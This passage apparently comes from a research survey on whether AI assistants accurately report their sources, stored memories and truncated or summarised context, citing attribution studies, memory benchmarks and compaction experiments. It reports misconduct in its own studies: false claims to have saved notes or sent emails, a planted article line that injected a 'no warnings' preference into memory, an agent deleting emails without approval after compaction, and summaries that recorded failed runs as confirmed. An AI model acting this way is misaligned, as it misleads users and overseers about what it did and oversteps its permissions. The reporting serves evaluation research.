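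ContextCite keeps the model's answer fixed and splits the context into sentences. It then removes a random selection of them, about half on average, and computes how probable the original answer would have been with the rest. After repeating this, usually at least 32 times, it fits a simple formula:

$$\ln \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *v_i* is 1 if sentence *i* was kept and 0 if it was removed, *f(v)* is the probability of the original answer given the kept sentences, and *b* is a constant. The weight *w_i* estimates how much sentence *i* raised the log-odds of the answer. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. When Llama-3-8B answered questions about Wikipedia articles, 95% of its statements had at most six sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability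 by a factor of two or more.

Random removal also helps when two sentences give the same information. If Maren's handbook states the €4,000 limit twice, removing either sentence alone may change nothing. But about a quarter of random selections leave out both, so the method can detect that they matter.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on planted instructions that had changed a model's answer. It ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. It works less well when sentences depend on each other, because removing one can change whom "he" refers to in the next. It also takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer.

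If an answer comes entirely from training, ContextCite should find no influential sentence. In the Paris case, though, the result depends on how one measures influence. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 99.9% with the document and 97% without it. The document hardly affects which answer the model gives, but it raises the log-odds from 3.5 to 6.9, so ContextCite would give the document's sentence a substantial weight. Whether that counts as using the document is partly a matter of definition.

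A model's citations can support its answer without matching the documents that influenced it, so checking only for support can miss the mismatch. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes an answer that cited exactly the two documents it should have. When the researchers removed documents one at a time, removing one of the cited documents had only a weak effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. The uncited documents may have mattered because several described other American filmmakers, which made "American" a more likely answer. This single example does not show how common such mismatches are.

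### Citations added after the fact

A model might answer from training, then look for a passage that seems to match and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They tested for it in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere designed for answering from retrieved documents. After the model answered a question and cited its sources, they took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again.

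When an answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if that document had been relevant but uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that these figures lack a control. The effect of the added words is how much more often the model cites the document with them than without them. They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often it cited each kind of document without the added words. For random documents, this baseline was close to zero.

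The baseline is zero for a document that the model had not cited, because removing the added words restores the original prompt and the model repeats its original answer. But if the model had already cited the document elsewhere, the baseline is 100% when any citation in the answer counts. With the added words, the model cited such documents in 79% to 90% of answers, so the addition made a citation less likely. A high raw figure for these documents, such as the 55%, is therefore hard to interpret.

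The main test moved four words at a time into documents the model had not cited. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

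Across three sets of questions about Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences, or 13%. On a fourth set, which used other web pages, it moved for 2.9%. These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the two studies differ in model, prompt and which answers they counted.

A citation that moves shows that the model is matching words, at least in part. It does not show that the original answer came from training, since the model may have read it in the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan also note that the altered passage contains some of the answer's words, so citing it could be a clumsy attempt to follow the instructions. The 13% therefore does not estimate how often citations misstate the source. A citation that does not move also doesn't prove that the model used the cited passage to produce its answer.

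Training a model to find correct answers did not fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was right. None was detectably better than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web pages. The agents read fixed passages instead of searching, so they might behave differently in normal use.

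Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what inside Llama-3.1-8B makes it add a citation. They ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, copied internal activity from one run to the other, and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation or end the sentence. For a question about the capital of Uganda, copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, although the question's text was the same in both runs. The model seems to detect that the document and the question mention the same name. The activity at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

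This result resembles the finding that a model's report of its source depends heavily on the stored keys and values of the question. In both cases, the model may be responding to signs that a relevant document is available, which are usually present when it uses the document. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not test whether the same computation also produces the citation.

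## Claims to remember earlier conversations

When Maren's assistant said "you told me that last week," it was probably relying on a stored note. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry information from one chat to the next in different ways, and their makers have changed these designs so often that an accurate description of an assistant's memory can be out of date a few months later.

### What the products carry over

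OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources ChatGPT may draw on as past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Saved memories are separate notes, while a newer version of the feature keeps a broader summary and updates it continually. When replying, ChatGPT adds whatever seems relevant, but it does not search the user's history every time.

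Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two features. One saves notes by topic during a chat, so a new deadline the user mentions is already available in the next conversation. The other, for paying users, searches past chats, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call.

Gemini refers to past chats and generates "personalised insights" from them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). It also keeps a list of instructions the user has asked it to save.

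| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can inspect | A summary, plus sources under some replies | Every stored topic, plus links to past chats it refers to | A summary, which they can also request in a chat |
| Turning memory off | Past chats stay and may produce new memories if the user turns it on again | "Pause" keeps the notes but stops using them; "reset" deletes them | Users can turn off memory and, separately, the summary |
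| Deleting a past chat | A saved memory made from it may remain | Notes made from it remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies |

These designs give the model little information about its own memory. It has the notes that the software inserted and the results of any search it ran, but not the notes that the software left out as irrelevant or the chats that a search failed to find. If its context contains no notes, the user may have turned memory off, nothing may be stored, or the software may have left out every stored note as irrelevant. The model can distinguish these cases only if the software also tells it about the settings, and neither OpenAI's page nor Anthropic's explains whether it does.

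### "I remember that"

A claim such as "You told me that" is true if an earlier conversation contained the information and some record of it has reached the current context. The information can be correct even when the claim to remember it is false. For example, if Maren has connected her Gmail account, the assistant may have learned that the choir has 34 singers from the treasurer's email rather than from an earlier conversation.

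The answer may also come from training. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory software, gives an example in which a conversation included the claim that fortune cookies originated in Los Angeles. When the model was later asked where they originated, the software returned no memories, and the model answered "San Francisco" from its own knowledge. If the claim had been San Francisco instead, the same answer would have looked like a memory.

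Links to earlier chats are better evidence than the model's claim to remember them. Maren can use the links to check whether she said something, but not whether the reply depended on it. OpenAI warns that the sources shown under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it.

Notes can also disappear without the user deleting them. When Anthropic moved users to its new memory system, it offered them an export of their old notes in case Claude seemed to have forgotten something.

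### "I have no access to past chats"

A model's statement that it can't remember earlier conversations is true only if its context contains nothing from them and it has no tool to search them. This was normal for early chatbots, and text about them contains many such disclaimers. A model that learned the disclaimer in training may repeat it even after the product gives it access to earlier chats.

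Claude's memory features changed several times within about a year. When Anthropic introduced searches of past chats in August 2025, a spokesperson said Claude would not build a profile of the user, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. In March 2026 Anthropic gave all users persistent memory, as Syracuse University told its staff and students. A model trained on data up to late 2025 could have learned a description of Claude that was accurate at the time but false by the time people used the model.

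The memory features of ChatGPT and Gemini have also changed. According to OpenAI's older announcement *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, temporary chats "won't use memory", but users can now choose whether they do. A March 2026 Google help page stated that Gemini's voice conversations were excluded from personalisation based on past chats. By June, these conversations could use memories of past chats, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

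A model's identity isn't enough to determine whether it can remember earlier conversations. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, uses memory when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the user's own computer. A model that had learned "Claude has memory" would be wrong in a local session.

The disclaimer can also be literally true and still mislead. Claude's free plan includes memory but not search of past chats, so the assistant can't open last week's conversation but may have a note from it.

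### "I've saved that"

A model can say it will remember something without saving it. In ChatGPT, the model saves a memory by calling a tool named "bio". In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified saved memories by looking for this tool's confirmation, "model set context updated". If the model never calls the tool, the log contains no confirmation and the next chat contains no note. An Anthropic help article describes a similar problem, in which Claude falsely claims to have sent emails.

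The product's rules may also prevent Claude from saving something. Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, immigration status or criminal history, even if the user asks, and Anthropic states that Claude will tell the user so. By default, it also doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health. A user can allow these, but an outdated version of the mobile app still won't save them or show the notice that normally accompanies such a save. If Maren mentions her asthma and the assistant promises to remember it, an outdated app may prevent it from keeping that promise.

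Sometimes the software saves only part of the information. Garg and colleagues found that in Mem0, a memory system in which a model saves facts through tool calls, the model made too few calls to capture all the details of longer texts. If the model then said "I've saved that", the claim would be only partly true.

Users can check the stored notes themselves. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, for example, explains that anything a user asks Gemini to remember appears on a settings page, where the user can edit or delete it.

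### "I've forgotten that"

If a user asks the assistant to forget that the treasurer is leaving, the request puts that information in the context. The model can still use it while writing "I've forgotten that." At most, that reply can mean that the software has deleted a saved note or that later chats won't receive the information.

Deleting one saved memory may not remove the information it contains. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared the information, and to remove it from summaries, files and connected apps. ChatGPT also has an option called "Don't mention this again", which makes it refer to the information less often but doesn't delete the information from its source. When Gemini has learned something from a connected app, the user has to delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app. Otherwise Gemini may find the information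 again in whichever place remains. Google says Gemini may take days to reflect the deletion of an email or photo from a connected app.

Advice about forgetting can also go out of date. In Claude's older memory system, which some business customers still have, deleting a chat also removes its content from memory. In the new system, the notes remain after the chat is deleted. The advice "Delete the chat and I'll forget it" is therefore correct only for users of the older system.

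### What ChatGPT had stored about its users

Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT histories that 80 people had requested under European data protection law and then donated. Of these people, 65 had at least one saved memory, and they had 2,050 saved memories in total.

Users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save only 84 of these memories, or 4%. It had saved the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", so they may have missed some phrased differently, but probably too few to change the overall result. Unrequested saving may therefore be part of the problem, along with false promises to save.

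The researchers found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said, which leaves about 330 that were not. Psychological information, such as a person's feelings, beliefs or goals, appeared in 52%. About 7% contained information that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save such information unless asked. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and on a sample of 100 entries it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on the legal categories.

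A note based on a real conversation can still mislead later. One example in the paper describes a user who "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". That may accurately record one evening's conversation, but the wording presents the fear as a lasting fact about the person.

### Storing, updating and answering

If an assistant gives the wrong answer about an earlier chat, the software may have failed to store the fact, kept an outdated version, or given the right note to a model that misused it. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured storage, updating and answering separately. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, along with a record of what the software should store and when it should update that information.

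The conversations also contained traps, in which the assistant says something false about the user and the user does not confirm it. In one, the assistant claims to remember that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph. Software that stores Mark as a friend treats the assistant's mistake as information from the user.

These are the results for four of the memory systems, in conversations of about 160,000 tokens per user. The traps column is 100% minus the paper's score for resisting traps.

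| System | True facts stored | Traps stored | Updates correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 35.3% |

Memobase stored the smallest share of the traps, but mainly because it stored so little overall. Mem0 stored true facts and traps at almost the same rate. If we treat the traps as negative cases, the balanced accuracy of these four systems is between 47% and 60%, so most of them barely distinguished what the user had said from what the assistant had wrongly attributed to the user. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the traps were designed to resemble true facts.

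Most failed updates were omissions. Mem0 missed 74% of the changes it should have made, often because it had never stored the original fact. Errors at these stages carried over into the answers. Depending on the system, 15% to 30% of questions got wrong or made-up answers, and another 18% to 35% got no answer because the software lacked the needed memory.

Adding irrelevant conversation to reach a million tokens per user made some systems much worse. Mem0 then stored only 3.2% of the true facts. MemOS stored 81.9% of them, more than before, but it also stored 71% of the traps.

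GPT-4o wrote and graded the answers. A newer model might use the same notes better, but it couldn't recover a fact that the software had never stored. Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, the system with the best overall results. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't use any of these systems.

Low storage rates also make "you never told me that" a risky claim. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Maren once mentioned the choir's budget, and the software stores 43% of such facts. The formula for failed searches shows that finding no note raises the probability that she never mentioned it from 50% to only about 64%, even if the software never misses a stored note.

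### A passing remark becomes a trait

A model can misrepresent a source when it first writes a note about it. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five models help with an everyday task, such as organising a garage or planning a menu. During the chat, the user said they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Each model then wrote notes for later conversations.

Three models recorded the remark in every case, GPT-6 Luna in 99% of cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 78%. In one note, GPT-6 Luna wrote, "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult". The note leaves out that this came from a single remark during an unrelated task. The user had spoken in fairly general terms, though, so the model did not entirely invent the generalisation.

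The problem is clearer in a comparison condition, where the user asked for a two-line summary of a news article. In 45% of cases, GLM-5.3 Flash noted a lasting preference for brevity, although the request was only about that article.

In another condition, the article contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro always saved it as the user's own preference, although the user had expressed no such preference. A typical Gemini note read that the user "does not want warnings, caveats or extra details".

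This is a source error, because the models attributed words from a web page to the user. The article was inside the user's message, so the role marker alone could not have prevented the mistake. But the two models saved the line in at least 98% of cases even when it came from a search result the user had not pasted in. GLM-5.3 Flash saved a preference for brevity less often with the search result (36% of cases) than with the article (65%).

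In the next chat, the software inserted the note under a heading describing it as something the assistant remembered about the user. A model that read this note perfectly would still be wrong if it told the user, "You've said you don't want warnings." The article is no longer in the context, and the note doesn't indicate that the preference came from it. Researchers who tested only how accurately the second model reads its context would find no error, because the mistake happened earlier, when the first model still had the whole conversation and could have recorded where the words came from.

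The planted notes affected advice on unrelated subjects. When the notes were in memory, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out something critical, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the planted line. When asked where to put a petrol generator out of the rain, Gemini replied "Under an eave or awning" and did not warn about carbon monoxide.

Cahyono tested five inexpensive models and had them write notes after every chat. Real products don't always save notes after a chat, and they may filter the notes. The error is avoidable, since Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the planted preference and GPT-6 Luna never saved the part about warnings. Cahyono recommends that memory software store the source of each note and not save preferences that come from documents.

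### Declining when nothing is stored

MemFail stores a short essay about an invented person in an assistant's notes, then asks the assistant about someone else. For example, the notes record that Yuki Tanaka avoids shellfish, and the question is whether Noah Brooks eats it. The correct answer is that there is no information about Noah Brooks.

All four memory systems in the study did well on these questions. Mistakes became more common when the software supplied more notes, because more of the notes were about other people. GPT-5-mini, which wrote the answers, sometimes correctly reported that it did not remember the person, but then based its answer on someone else's habits.

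Notes can also omit the condition that makes a fact useful. One essay described a man named Thorne who builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The software's notes included his hobby and his motivation chart but not the threshold. When the question put his motivation at 5, the model answered that he would "probably not" start a full new build but might tinker, rather than simply answering no. If the model had claimed to remember when Thorne builds his figures, it would have overstated what its notes contained.

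To find where such information was lost, MemFail also used GPT-5-mini as the judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer, all the stored notes and the notes supplied to the answering model. For each fact that the answer needed, it decided whether the software had failed to store the fact, lost a detail or failed to retrieve it, or whether the answering model had failed to use it. Its labels matched human labels 98.4% of the time. MemFail does not test whether a model can report which notes it used, because GPT-5-mini did not have to name them when it answered the questions.

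HaluMem, MemFail and Cahyono's experiments also don't test whether an assistant correctly reports if its memory is on or if a save succeeded, so they cannot show how often assistants give outdated disclaimers or make false promises to save. A researcher could test this by running the same model with memory on, paused, empty and unavailable. They could ask the same questions each time and compare the answers with the settings and the log.

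### Mistakes users can easily make

The ChatGPT audit shows that, at least for the people who donated their data, an assistant can save a long list of notes without being asked. Many users may assume that it remembers only what they ask it to.

Users can also easily mistake ChatGPT's memory summary for a complete list. OpenAI warns that it may omit details, whereas Anthropic describes Claude's list of topics as everything Claude remembers. Even if Maren finds nothing about the treasurer in ChatGPT's summary, ChatGPT may still bring him up, because it can also draw on her past chats.

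Turning off personalisation for one chat can give a false sense of privacy. In Gemini, this stops the chat from using earlier ones, but Google may still save that chat and use it to personalise later ones. Preventing that requires a temporary chat. ChatGPT's temporary chats do not create memories either, but if a user saves one, it becomes a regular chat and can influence later replies.

An assistant could also truthfully tell Maren that it has no record of a conversation while the company still has a copy. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even after the user deletes them, though it disconnects them from the user's account.

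## Claims after earlier text has been cut or summarised

Software can also remove text from a model's context in the middle of a conversation. When Maren asked for a copy of everything, the assistant printed about two dozen messages and said, "This is our whole conversation." Those were all the messages still in its context. Whether it could have known about the earlier ones depends on what trace of them, if any, the software left there.

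### How software shortens a conversation

Inspect, a program for testing AI models, can shorten a conversation in several ways, which the UK AI Security Institute describes in its documentation. Inspect counts the tokens in the model's input. When they approach a limit, by default 90% of the context window, it removes or replaces part of the history. These are its default settings for three of the methods:

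| Method | What Inspect removes | What the model still has |
|---|---|---|
| Trim | The oldest fifth of the conversation | System messages, the task's opening messages and the rest of the conversation |
| Edit | Old reasoning, then old tool results | All other messages, the last three tool results and a record of each earlier tool call |
| Summary | The whole conversation so far | System messages, the task's opening messages and a summary written by a model |

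When the context fills up again, Inspect repeats the process. A second summary covers only what came after the first, so it can't restore anything the first left out.

Before trimming a conversation, Inspect can warn the model to save anything important, if the model has a tool for saving notes to files. The documentation describes no notice after trimming, so the model's context may jump from the opening messages to a much later one. Inspect keeps the full history outside the model's view, so a researcher can use it to check the model's claims about earlier messages.

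Some text may disappear before anyone summarises it, because the request for a summary also has to fit in the context window. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper about a small coding agent, gives the number of tokens of history that its summariser can receive as

$$C = \max(1,\; W - \tau(P) - \lfloor 0.2\,W \rfloor)$$

where *W* is the size of the window, *τ(P)* is the length of the instruction to summarise, and a fifth of the window is kept free for the summary. With a window of 100,000 tokens and an instruction of 1,000, *C* is 79,000. If the history has reached 90,000 tokens, the software drops at least 11,000 tokens of the oldest turns first, and nothing in them can reach the summary. It then builds a new context from the system messages, the original task, a line announcing that a summary follows, and the summary.

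Anthropic's Claude Code starts compaction when its estimated token count comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable limit, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. It also reloads the project's main instruction file and up to five recently changed files from disk, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), but for any file over 5,000 tokens the model receives only the location.

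Coding agents often tell the model about compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) quotes the notice in Pi, an open-source coding agent: "The conversation history before this point was compacted into the following summary". Claude Code also tells the model that the summary may be out of date and where to read the full transcript.

### Why a model cannot detect an unmarked cut

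Suppose the software removes old messages, adds no notice and sends the remaining text as a new request. Let *C(h)* be the text that remains of a history *h*. The model's probability of making a report *r* depends only on that text, so for two histories that leave the same text,

$$C(h_1) = C(h_2) \;\Rightarrow\; P(r \mid h_1) = P(r \mid C(h_1)) = P(r \mid C(h_2)) = P(r \mid h_2)$$

If a short conversation and the remains of a long one consist of exactly the same tokens, the model does the same computation in both cases and cannot tell them apart. A more capable model or longer reasoning would not help. This argument assumes only that removed text no longer reaches the model, an assumption that *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) also makes in its formal account of compaction.

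For example, imagine 200 contexts in 100 identical pairs. In one member of each pair, the two dozen messages are the whole conversation. In the other, the software has silently removed sixty earlier messages. A model that always answers "this is our whole conversation" is right 100 times out of 200. If it gives that answer with probability *q*, it is right in a share *q* of the complete conversations and 1 − *q* of the cut ones, so its balanced accuracy is

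$$\frac{q + (1 - q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever *q* is. By contrast, "these are all the messages I have" is true in both members of every pair.

### Traces that a cut can leave

Cuts usually leave some evidence. If the oldest remaining message is "Then let's go with the second option," the model can infer that somebody had listed options. This doesn't prove that text was cut, since the user may be referring to an email or another chat. A cut at a change of topic may leave no reference to what came before.

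Summarising can hide a loss more completely than cutting, because the summariser rewrites the text around the missing part. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 read ten invented facts once, from a file that the researchers then deleted. The first summary contained none of them. Every summary in the experiment contained either all ten facts or none, so the model never had a partial list that might have suggested some were missing.

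An inserted notice gives the model direct evidence of a cut. Woolford and Suzuki examined how much such notices help, using a real coding session in which Qwen3.8-27B had settled on a plan but not yet written any code for it. They restarted the session repeatedly from just before its first compaction. The model followed its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, and in 13 of 35 runs with Pi's usual summary and notice.

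The researchers also designed a method that keeps the user's messages and the model's visible text word for word, tells the model what is missing and lets it search the old history. With this method, the model followed the plan in 24 of 35 runs. Without the explanations of what was missing, it did so in 20, a difference that could easily be chance. But the explanations seem to have changed what the model searched for. It made 37 searches in each condition, and eight of those made with the explanations were about earlier decisions or the design, compared with none of those made without them. The runs all used a single coding task, so other tasks might give different results.

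*Memory in the Loop* (2026) describes models that had to keep to five constraints while seeing only a recent stretch of the conversation. They scored 0 out of 5 in every run, whether or not the researchers had told them about the limit, and improved only when they had a way to keep the information, such as a memory tool. The score measured only how well they did the task, so a model that knows about the limit might describe its context more accurately and still fail.

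Stored computations can also remain after the text that produced them is removed, as in the cache experiments of Afendulev and colleagues. If the software keeps the cache, a model can give different reports for two contexts with the same visible tokens. If the software sends the remaining text as a new request, the model no longer has the computations from the removed text.

### Asking models whether text is missing

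Models may miss a gap even when there is evidence of it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) deleted the last half of a model's written reasoning in a random half of cases, then asked the model whether anyone had changed its reasoning. On two of the three question sets, most results for the four open-weight models were not significantly better than chance. Models did somewhat better on competition maths, but they performed at chance when nobody had warned them that changes were possible.

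The models also struggled to locate missing steps. Even when told that a step had been removed, every model identified its position less than 10% of the time on one set of questions, but they located an inserted, irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on the same questions. Models did no better with their own reasoning than with another model's, so they were probably relying on oddities in the text.

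The poor results are surprising, because reasoning that stops halfway should often lack a conclusion. But reasoning models may reach an answer early and spend the rest checking it, so the first half could look complete. The test also removed recent reasoning rather than old messages, so it is only a rough guide to how models would answer Maren.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether they detected something. A researcher who asks only about altered texts could therefore easily overestimate a model's ability to detect changes. Napa and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving half of the texts unchanged.

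Some models report that information is gone. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers compressed 2,000 facts about drugs in Claude's context to about a thirty-seventh of their length. When asked about 20 of the facts, Claude answered 40% of the questions correctly and said the information was lost for the other 60%, so it gave no wrong answers. With only 20 questions, a model that was wrong 10% of the time would still have about a one in eight chance of making no mistakes. The questions were also about specific facts that Claude could look for in the summary, whereas Maren's request for "everything" gave the assistant nothing specific to look for.

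Recovering part of the old text can make a model falsely confident. In one of Woolford and Suzuki's runs, which used another compaction method, the model retrieved its earlier searches and file readings but not the conclusions it had drawn from them, then wrote, "Now I have the complete context". In another run, the model concluded from a partial search result that something had "never actually been verified" when it had been.

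### Instructions that disappear

When a summary drops an instruction, a model can describe its context accurately and still be wrong about what the user asked for. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b tools for reading and deleting emails. They asked it to suggest emails to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to." When the context passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it. A scripted message then asked the model to continue but did not approve any deletion.

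In 100 sessions, the model never deleted an email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The instruction remained after compaction in only 25 sessions. The model deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the message, so they may not be fully independent.

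When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, the model still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing instruction does not fully explain the deletions. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. A model that read that summary correctly would have given the wrong answer if the user had asked what the task was.

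They then built a larger test, CONPACT, which places 15 different instructions in 50 long contexts for each of three kinds of work: chat, tool use and research. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the instructions, though GPT-5.4-mini kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the instructions given at the start.

In the tool-use contexts, the best retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens, and it fell as the contexts grew longer. Summarising models were usually more likely to keep instructions that appeared late in the conversation, and calling an instruction important helped somewhat. The chat contexts may have been unusually hard, because the researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations to make each one. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues.

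Wang and colleagues got much better results by copying instructions separately instead of relying on the summariser to keep them. A small model read only the user's messages and copied any instructions into a list, which the software added to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions. On questions with one answer that followed the instruction and one that broke it, the share of answers that followed it rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

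More capable models also lose instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Among the models that regularly needed compaction, the two with the largest context windows had nearly the same task scores however early it happened. The agents could reread their own files to continue the work, but the rules existed only in the context. A successful project is therefore little evidence that the agent still has all the user's instructions.

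A summary can also change an instruction without dropping it. *Slipstream* (2026) describes an agent that had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave another untouched. The summary included an instruction to remove a function "from everywhere", and the code broke when the agent followed it.

### A wrong total without the prices

A shortened context can contain a mistake but none of the information needed to correct it. Kwon (2026) tested this in *Reclaim Evaluation* with shopping sums and logic puzzles. In one sum, someone buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, which comes to $46. A false remark that the pens cost $27 in total leads the model to an answer of $55, and several more turns build on that figure. The model then starts a new session with only a short note about the old one. The user says the pen subtotal is wrong and asks the model to check it, but does not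 give the right answer.

Kwon compared three kinds of note under the same character limit. The padded note was at least as long as the one that kept the prices. The table shows how often two models recovered the right total in the most heavily compressed condition:

| Note | What it kept | Llama 3.1 8B | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossy | The wrong total | 0% | 0% |
| Padded | The wrong total and irrelevant text | 0% | 0% |
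| Source-first | The quantities and prices | 99% | 100% |

The zeros follow from the design, since nobody can recalculate a total without the prices. The padded note shows that extra text alone did not help. When all three notes still contained the prices, the source-first note had no consistent advantage, and Llama sometimes did better with the padded one. In the logic puzzles, a lossy note could still preserve a useful clue. Grok recovered the answer 50% of the time with the most compressed note and 96% of the time with the note that kept the source.

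Kwon's main finding is that when models couldn't recover the answer, a note with a wrong answer was worse than an empty one. With an empty note, both Llama and Grok always declined to give a total. With the lossy note, Llama gave a wrong total in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. All of Grok's wrong answers, and more than half of Llama's, repeated the old $55-type error exactly.

Four of the eight models gave more wrong answers with the lossy note than with the empty one, by 83 percentage points for DeepSeek, 57 for Grok, 39 for Qwen and 17 for Llama. Qwen answered wrongly more than 90% of the time with the lossy note, so it must often have invented answers with the empty one too. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer with either note, although GPT-4o-mini did so consistently only when it always picked the most probable token.

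Models' ability to decline depended partly on the software. Many programs require a model to fill in a form, and Kwon tested a form with a compulsory number field. With the lossy note, GPT-5.4 entered the old wrong total 72% of the time, Opus 85% and Sonnet 100%. With the empty note, no model entered that number, although most had to make up a different one. When the field also accepted "INSUFFICIENT", these three models never gave a wrong total.

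A similar result appeared in a simulated shop, where the models had to handle a customer's order. When they could pass the case to a human, GPT-5.4 and Opus always did. Without that option, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange 79% of the time, while Opus made it 4% of the time and usually refused to act.

Keeping the prices causes a different problem when the list is too long for the note. Opus added up the prices it had and gave the result as the full total in all 96 cases. Kwon then added a line with the number of original items the note contained. With this line, Opus declined or pointed out the gap in 94 of 96 cases, once explaining that "one of the original 16 items is missing and cannot be included." Llama did so in six.

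The number of items in a note can look complete even when irrelevant items have displaced relevant ones, for example in a note with room for sixteen. For sums, Kwon also tried a check that doesn't rely on the next model. Before saving the note, the software recalculated the total from it and compared the result with the total from the full list. The check caught every shortened list in the test.

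Most of these notes followed templates and contained errors that Kwon had planted. Llama declined to repeat any of its own ten arithmetic mistakes after losing the prices. Real summaries may also keep more of the source. With a common summary tool, Llama recovered 38% of the totals when it had written the summaries itself and 88% when Claude Sonnet had written them. The experiments still show that whether a model admits that information is missing can change with a single line in its notes or a field on a form.

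### Unfinished work recorded as finished

A summary can keep a statement but omit the circumstances that made it doubtful. Tamba (2026), in *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, documented this in Claude Code. Some commands ran too long, and the system stopped them after they had printed partial output. The compaction summaries recorded that output as confirmed results, and later sessions relied on it without checking it.

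In one case, the summary recorded two runs as successful. The output file contained eleven errors and no successful entries, according to a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog about the study. A different version of Claude accepted the false result in a later session.

This is a source error. The summariser had evidence that some text appeared on the screen, but recorded that the program had finished and saved its results. The summary left out the exit code, a number showing that the system had stopped the command. A later model would need the output file or the original log to discover the mistake.

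The evidence is narrow. Tamba describes four instances from one 48-hour workflow and gives no estimate of how often this happens.

Woolford and Suzuki found a related error in their coding session. Before compaction, Qwen had worked out how to add a feature. Pi's summariser did not receive the private reasoning that contained this decision, and 26 of its 35 summaries flatly stated that the approach was impossible. In some runs, Qwen then treated this claim as its own finding. In one, it wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API", although it had not confirmed this. Still, a negative summary did not reliably determine what Qwen did next, and in several runs it rejected the summary's conclusion after rereading the code.

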